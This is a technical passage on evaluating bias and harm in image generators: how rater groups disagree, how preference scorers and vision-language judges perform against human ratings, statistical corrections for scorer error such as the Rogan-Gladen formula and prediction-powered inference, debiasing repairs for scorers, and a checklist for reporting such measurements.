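| Rater group | No group named | Group named | Group named, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Women | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| Gen X | 0.024 | 0.216 | 0.225 |
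| Millennial | 0.023 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Gen Z | 0.026 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Black | 0.009 | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| East Asian | 0.033 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Latinx | 0.019 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| South Asian | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| White | 0.029 | 0.235 | 0.236 |

The average correlation was 0.024 with the basic prompt and 0.23 with the prompt that named a group, but much of this improvement may come from explaining the scale. The prompt that named a group also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the basic prompt asked for a score between 0 and 4 without defining either end. If a model sometimes treated 0 as very unsafe and 4 as safe, the correlation would be near zero.

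These results also don't show that the model adopted a group's point of view. If it had, its scores as a Gen Z Black woman should match the ratings of Gen Z Black women better than its scores as a Gen X White man do. The published table can't be used to check this because it includes only combinations where the model's assigned group matches the raters' group. Better general judgment of harm would raise the correlation with every group, which is roughly what happened.

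Gemma is also a small model from 2025, and larger ones may do better. Saakyan and colleagues included reasoning models and models fine-tuned on ratings in their tests, but still found the models unreliable as substitutes for raters from different cultures. The fine-tuned models were more useful for predicting which items people from different cultures would disagree about. A developer could use such a model to decide which images need a wider range of human raters.

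### Cultural judgments in ten countries

Groups can also disagree about whether an image shows their own culture accurately. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, collected 3,637 images from four generators, using 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, considering both the details stated in the prompt and unstated ones that people would expect, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

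In 44% of their judgments, the raters found something missing or wrong. Their reliability was 0.32 for how well the image matched the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Raters from the same country therefore didn't agree much, which matters when interpreting the scores of automatic instruments. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

| Compared with human ratings | Match to prompt | Overall score |
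|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore, using GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.17 | 0.14 |

VIEScore is a vision-language judge, while UnifiedReward falls between a judge and a preference scorer because it is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained further on human preferences and ratings. That training roughly doubled the model's agreement with people on cultural images, even though the training data didn't focus on culture.

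Nayak and colleagues conclude that existing measures correlate poorly with human judgment. The correlations are low, but on prompt match the best measures came fairly close to the agreement between two people. The measures failed more clearly on image quality, where UnifiedReward's correlation was only 0.17 and that of DeQA, a model built specifically to judge image quality, was about zero.

Of the four main preference scorers, the test included only HPSv2, which did relatively poorly at predicting the raters' overall scores. Nayak and colleagues suggest that its training data lacked variety in annotators and prompts. Two other explanations are at least as likely. HPSv2's annotators were told to put looks first, while the CulturalFrames raters cared more about the prompt (their overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with prompt match and 0.45 with image quality). The test also seems to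 have compared scores across different prompts, which would lower the correlation because each prompt adds an arbitrary offset to a preference score.

Comparing images made from the same prompt avoids the second problem. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) built 3,323 same-prompt pairs from the CulturalFrames data and checked how often each instrument picked the image that people had rated higher.

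| Instrument | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Text-image match | 52.6% |
| PickScore | Preference scorer | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language judge | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | Text-image match | 76.8% |
| Chang and Chen's model | Reward model trained on cultural ratings | 83.5% |

PickScore did much better than the CLIP score, so training on ordinary preferences carried over to some extent. It still ranked nearly a third of the pairs wrongly, even though Chang and Chen had removed the 9% with the closest human ratings, leaving easier cases. Their own model has an advantage because it trained on other pairs from the same collection. The final test used 15% of the pairs, or about 500, so PickScore's result has a margin of error of roughly 4 points and its deficit against GPT-4o is uncertain.

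The CulturalFrames ratings also show why an overall preference is a weak measure of stereotyping. Raters flagged between 10% and 16% of each generator's images as stereotypical, but these flags correlated only weakly with the overall score (−0.21). People often gave a good score to an image they considered stereotypical. A scorer trained on such overall scores would learn little about stereotypes, even if every rater had noticed them.

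### Scores that miss a cultural decline

A measure can also miss a change that people notice. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used image-editing models to alter pictures five times in a row, each time asking for an image that represented a given country. Reviewers from the study's six countries rated the original and the results of the first, third and fifth edits for image quality and cultural representation. Their ratings fell sharply as the edits accumulated, but the CLIP score stayed flat or rose slightly. An image could keep matching the prompt while losing the details that made it convincing to someone from that country.

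The researchers also built a measure that looks up cultural information on Wikipedia, turns it into yes-or-no questions, and has a vision-language model answer them about the image. It matched the reviewers' choice of best image 73.8% of the time and worst image 83.7% of the time. Guessing among the four images would match 25% of the time.

That comparison is too generous. Since quality fell with each edit, a rule that always ranked the original best and the fifth edit worst might have done nearly as well without using the images. A better test would compare different images after the same number of edits. The study didn't include ImageReward, PickScore or the HPS series, so it can't show whether they would also have failed to detect the decline.

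### Community rubrics and a model judge

People from a community can also help write the definition that a judge applies. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people, some of them blind and low-vision residents of the UK and the others from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed images of six objects and explained what made each one acceptable. The researchers turned their answers into lists of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

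The lists captured knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. When the researchers asked it to write its own criteria for a braille notetaker, its criteria required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user couldn't see.

Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the community's criteria to 50 new images of each object, and compared the results with a research team member's judgments. The two matched on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. For five of the six objects, GPT-4o approved more images than the person did.

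Most of the images were inappropriate, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The second-to-last column below shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the person. The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. Both columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Object | Approved by person | Approved by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image is rejected | Approximate kappa |
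|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0.00 |

A judge that rejected every image would have matched or beaten GPT-4o for every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o approved 17% of the racing boat images although none of them met the criteria, so a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the generators could sometimes draw the boat correctly.

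GPT-4o was good at judging obvious features, such as whether a cane was white (98% agreement), but poor at judging shapes and arrangements, such as whether the dots formed a valid braille character (39%). Newer models may handle these better. Comparing agreement by criterion is useful with any model because it shows which questions still need a person.

The community's views were less uniform than the criteria suggest. Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers left out disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the dominant view within a community. The judge's ratings could closely match the criteria and still differ from the views of people whose opinions were left out.

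### The comparison that is missing

These studies test different instruments against different people:

| Study | Preference scorers tested | Other instruments tested | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE, by Rastogi and colleagues | None | Two safety classifiers; Gemma as a judge | 30 groups rated harm in a shared set of images |
| CulturalFrames, by Nayak and colleagues | HPSv2; UnifiedReward is a hybrid | Vision-language judges, text-match and quality measures | People in ten countries each rated images of their own country |
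| Chang and Chen | PickScore and their own model | CLIP score, VQAScore, GPT-4o | The CulturalFrames ratings, pooled |
| *Exposing Blindspots* | None | CLIP score, an aesthetic score, a question-answering measure | People in six countries each rated images of their own country |
| Johnson and colleagues | None | GPT-4o as a judge | Researchers applied criteria from three communities |

None of them compares how well a preference scorer agrees with different groups of raters about harm or bias. The matched-image audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues varied the people in the images, not the people judging them. The BAFIS votes on bias can't be separated by group because the website collected no personal information. The nearest equivalent is a study of text models, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025). It audited reward models for language models across nine attributes,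 including age, gender and ethnicity, and found significant differences in how well the models agreed with different groups. Image scorers may well show the same pattern, but this has yet to be tested.

Existing image datasets aren't suited to the test. DIVE has ratings from many groups but only one image per prompt, and raw preference scores aren't comparable between prompts. CulturalFrames has up to four images per prompt, but people from only one country rated each image. A suitable dataset would have several images per prompt, each rated by every group. For each group, a researcher could then calculate how often the scorer ranked the image that the group considered less harmful higher, and compare that with how often the group's members agreed with each other.

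### One standard or several

Developers can respond to disagreement between groups by applying one written policy to everyone. A safety filter has to pass or block each image, and a policy makes those decisions consistent. Without one, the verdict on a borderline image could depend on which five raters saw it. A policy also gives people a text they can challenge. But it reflects the views of whoever wrote it, and the DIVE results suggest that raters who follow a policy can miss bias that many other people recognise.

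The alternative is to report each group's ratings separately. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), a study of text models, argues that disagreement often treated as noise may be "an essential safety signal", and that averaging the ratings can exclude the people most likely to notice a harm. Separate results would also show a developer when an image troubles few people overall but most people in one group.

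Agreement with each group is hard to check for individual images when the groups are small. Suppose a developer flags an image whenever at least half of the raters in any ethnic group call it harmful, and there are five groups of six raters, which is close to DIVE's numbers. Suppose also that 20% of people in every group find a particular image harmful, so the groups don't differ. The chance that at least three of the six raters in a given group object is about 10%, and the chance that this happens in at least one group is about 41%. The rule would therefore often flag images that only a minority of each group finds harmful. Averages over hundreds of images are much steadier, so group results are better suited to evaluating a generator or a policy than to deciding about one picture.

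Group averages can also hide disagreement within a group. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected harm ratings of text prompts from US annotators, found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than a single consensus. Tailored predictions could suit a setting that lets each user choose what to see. They help less with a picture that demeans a third party, because the person it harms may not be the one using the generator.

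A developer can keep one policy for blocking images and use group ratings to find harms it doesn't cover. If Black, Latinx and South Asian raters keep flagging a kind of stereotype that policy raters pass, the developer can add it to the policy with a definition and examples. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) warn against choosing raters simply because their group gives higher harm scores. They argue that developers should involve the people an image could harm, however high or low those people's harm scores are.

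## Correcting, validating and reporting a measurement

Developers can also use human ratings to correct an automatic measurement. This matters most when they compare groups, because a measurement whose errors differ between groups can show a gap that doesn't exist.

Suppose a generator makes many images of women and many of men, and 10% of each are toxic. On images of women, a scorer with a fixed cut-off catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On images of men, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. The share of images it flags is:

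women: (0.90 × 10%) + (0.05 × 90%) = 13.5%

men: (0.70 × 10%) + (0.02 × 90%) = 8.8%

The generator seems to make toxic images of women about 1.5 times as often as toxic images of men, although the true rates are equal. The scorer's accuracy does not reveal this error, because it is nearly the same for both groups, at 94.5% for images of women and 95.2% for images of men.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that the size of the error depends on each group's false alarms minus its missed images. For women, false alarms add 4.5 points and missed images remove 1, so the flagged share is 3.5 points too high. For men, false alarms add 1.8 points and missed images remove 3, so the flagged share is 1.2 points too low. These errors account for the entire 4.7-point gap between the two groups.

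Crayton found a similar problem in a test of language models. The models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up messages that applied different amounts of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged answers for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up. In one comparison of 300 matched cases, pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, a rise that could have been chance. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study can't show which figure people would support.

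### The error-rate correction

If a scorer's error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect. The observed rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it recovers the true rate for both groups:

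women: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

men: (0.088 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.10

To estimate the scorer's error rates, people label a random sample of each group's images, including images the scorer did not flag. If they labelled only flagged images, the sample would contain none of the toxic images the scorer missed, and the estimated detection rate would be 100%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains. When automatic labels are plentiful, it reduces to:

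variance = [(1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/H + t² × d(1 − d)/T] / (d − f)²

Here t is the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, while H and T are the numbers of harmless and toxic images that people labelled. In the example, a 95% margin of error of 2 points requires about 690 labelled images of women and 800 of men. A 2-point margin on the difference between the groups requires about 1,500 of each. With only 100 of each, about ten would be toxic, and the difference would have a margin of nearly 8 points.

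### When the correction fails

Using one set of error rates for both groups always widens the measured gap between them, because the correction formula divides the gap by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is less than 1. In the example, averaging the two groups' rates gives a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Correcting with these averages gives 13.1% for women and 6.9% for men, so the false gap grows from 4.7 points to 6.1.

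*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this, in which a language model graded two others on biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second. In the raw grades, it was 12.7 points behind, and after a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge's detection rate for the first model was only about 9 points above its false-alarm rate, and the correction divides by that small difference.

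If a scorer flags toxic and harmless images equally often, its results can't be corrected to estimate how many images are toxic. The same is true of a scorer that flags nothing, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out in a study of automated checks on customer-service agents. The study also warns that error rates must use the same unit as the reported figure. For example, a detection rate per image can't correct the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic image.

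Too few labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. Reports that do this should also give the uncorrected figure, because a rate of exactly zero can look more certain than it is.

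A scorer's error rates can also change with the images. A scorer that catches 90% of the toxic images in a benchmark may catch a smaller share in ordinary use, where toxic content may be less blatant. The correction accounts for changes in how common toxic images are, but not in how hard they are to recognise.

### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction uses human labels only to estimate the scorer's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the images. It starts with the automatic result for a large set of images and adjusts it by the average difference between human and automatic labels in a small random sample.

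Suppose the scorer flags 13.5% of 10,000 images of women as toxic. People label a random 400 of the 10,000 and call 44 toxic (11%), while the scorer flags 58 of the same 400 (14.5%). The scorer is 3.5 points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the full set is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%. The human labels alone would have given 11%, because the sample happened to contain slightly too many toxic images.

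A tuned version controls how much weight the automatic labels get:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (automatic rate in full set − automatic rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the scorer. The best λ depends on how closely the scorer tracks the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.66, which gives 10.3%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. The table shows how many human labels each method needs in the example for a margin of 2 points, assuming unlimited automatic labels.

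| Method | Women | Men | Difference (labels per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 860 | 860 | 1,730 |
| Error-rate correction | 690 | 800 | 1,490 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 380 | 420 | 800 |

The error-rate correction saves little human labelling. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. But a developer can reuse the error rates on a new set of images with a different share of toxic ones, provided the rates haven't changed, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample from the set it describes.

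Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels a scorer saves is roughly the squared correlation between its scores and human scores. In the example, the correlation for images of women is about 0.75, which saves about 56% of the labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which would save about 3%.

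The method also works with raw preference scores, which need no cut-off and don't have to use the same scale as the human ratings. To compare two generators, a developer can take the difference between their scores on each prompt, which cancels out the prompt's arbitrary offset. The developer can then adjust the average difference with human ratings of some of the pairs.

Neither method changes the decision on any single image, so a filter blocks the same images after a developer corrects its reported toxicity rate. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so where rater groups disagree, the developer should calculate a separate estimate from each group's labels.

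### Removing attractiveness from the score

A developer who uses a scorer to select images or tune a generator needs to change the scores themselves. Mannering and colleagues tried this for attractiveness, which raises the scores of most preference scorers. They adjusted each score with a simple formula:

adjusted score = original score + β0 × attractiveness + β1

If β0 is −2, for example, a face rated 0.8 for attractiveness loses one point more than a face rated 0.3. To choose β0 and β1, they minimised:

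squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and λ (different from the λ above) sets the balance between the terms.

Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 face images with each of five generators, fitted the formula on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It also fell for the other scorers and generators, though PickScore's correlation on images from Z-Image was still 0.11, down from 0.25.

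The repair is based on the assumptions that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt specifies it, and that a model trained on CelebA-HQ's labels can measure attractiveness. If those labels favour young women, the formula will lower the scores of images of young women whether or not the scorer had overrated them. It could also remove score differences that reflect real image quality, since badly drawn faces tend to look less attractive. The formula isn't designed to correct score gaps by race or gender, so a developer would have to repeat the matched-image test afterwards.

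The correction also wouldn't remove the bias from a leaderboard, because Mannering and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each generator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so the best β1 is the one that leaves the average score unchanged. A generator that produces more attractive faces would therefore keep its higher average. Fitting one formula to all the generators' images would avoid this.

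Mannering and colleagues show that the scores changed little, but they didn't test whether the adjusted scores still predict people's choices. A developer could measure accuracy on a standard preference test before and after the adjustment. Some loss would be acceptable, because raters favour attractive faces. Accuracy on pairs with equally attractive faces, or with no faces, should stay the same.

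### Training a scorer to prefer women

Cai and colleagues instead added a bias to cancel an existing one. They tuned a video generator that mostly showed men, using the scorer they had trained to prefer women. The generator's gender score fell from 0.80 to 0.31, which corresponds to a drop in the share of men from 90% to about 65%. After tuning, that share varied by ethnicity, from about 55% among East Asian people to 70% among Black people.

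They chose not to train a neutral scorer, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing skew. In theory, though, a scorer with no gender preference would leave the skew roughly unchanged rather than reinforce or correct it.

A counter-biased scorer suits only a generator with the opposite skew. It would make a balanced generator produce too many women, and it would score pictures of men too low if used to rank images. Its effect is also hard to predict. HPSv2.1, which has a much weaker preference for women, lowered the same generator's gender score further, to 0.23. Cai and colleagues suggest varying the mix of pairs that favour men and pairs that favour women until the generator's output is balanced, but they didn't test this.

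The repair targets only the number of men and women, so it doesn't address ethnic skew or stereotyped roles. Its effect on image quality is also uncertain, because most of the training labels depended only on gender and the scorer may have become worse at predicting people's choices. The published gender results don't show whether it did. Cai and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to exclude a group deliberately, and they recommend consulting the people affected before choosing a target.

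### Other repairs

Scoring each quality separately, as LLaVA-Reward does, lets a developer set a safety cut-off that an image's attractiveness cannot offset. But each score can still contain its own demographic bias, and someone has to decide how much each quality counts.

Another option is to give the scorer the rater's group as an input, so that it predicts a separate score for each group. This requires preference data linked to raters' backgrounds, which the main image preference datasets don't provide. For language models, Li and colleagues' audit *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* proposes a way to reduce differences in how reward models treat different groups. Even if a group-specific scorer works for images, a developer who can show only one picture must still choose which group's score to use.

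Developers can also correct the generator. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, use feedback from CLIP to adjust the generator's internal representation of the prompt during image generation, without changing the generator's weights. They report more balanced gender and race in Stable Diffusion's images for profession prompts. If a developer then uses a biased scorer to select images, it could undo this improvement.

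### What a report should contain

The definition of what is being measured should come before the instrument, as in the workshops run by Johnson and colleagues. The table can serve as a plan for a new measurement or a checklist for assessing someone else's.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Concept | A written definition of what counts as toxic, skewed or stereotyped, and who wrote it |
| Instrument | The exact scorer, judge or labeller, its version, any judge prompt, and how the team chose the cut-off |
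| Prompts | The full list, how many images each produced, and whether the prompts specify demographics |
| Reference distribution | For skew, the shares used for comparison and the reason for choosing them |
| Matched-image test | The standardised score gap between groups under the same prompt, with its direction |
| Human labels | How the team sampled the images, the number labelled for each depicted group, and the results for each rater group |
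| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals that include errors in the scorer as well as the limited number of images |
| Tuning | Whether anyone used the same scorer to filter training data, tune the generator or select its images |

For human labels, Fiedler recommends publishing the detection and false-alarm rates, with intervals, for each thing compared. Crayton adds that any change to the prompts, the definition or the scorer's version requires a new check. It also matters whether the image generator was tuned with the scorer, because the scorer may then be scoring images it helped to shape.

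Here is a short invented report:

> Generator B is safer and less biased than Generator A. We used each generator to make 2,000 images of people at work. The average PickScore rose from 20.9 to 21.4, and the share of images below our safety cut-off fell from 12% to 8%. Generator B's images of men and women received the same average score. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the scorer's safety decisions.

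The team doesn't define "safer" or "biased". PickScore predicts which images people like, so the team would need images labelled safe or unsafe to show that its PickScore cut-off separates the two. Prompts about people at work are also unlikely to produce much toxic content.

The equal averages for men and women don't measure how many of each appeared, and the team gives neither counts nor a reference distribution. The averages also don't show that the scorer is fair, because the images aren't matched. If the pictures of men were worse, a scorer that favoured men could still give both groups the same average.

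The scorer's 92% agreement with the reviewers may be no better than that of a scorer that never flags an image, which would also reach 92% if the reviewers judged 8% of the images toxic. The team doesn't say who the reviewers were, how it sampled the images they saw, or whether the error rates were the same for both generators.

With 2,000 images from each generator, the fall from 12% to 8% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But that margin only reflects the limited number of images, and a difference in the scorer's error rates between the two generators could still account for the fall. If the developers tuned Generator B with PickScore, they should also expect its higher average score whether or not the pictures improved.

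The team can claim only that Generator B's images get higher PickScores on these prompts. To show that B is safer, the team would need a written policy, prompts that sometimes produce toxic images, and human labels for a random sample of the resulting images from each generator. If the true rates of toxic images were near 12% and 8%, measuring the difference to within 2 percentage points with human labels alone would take about 1,700 images per generator.
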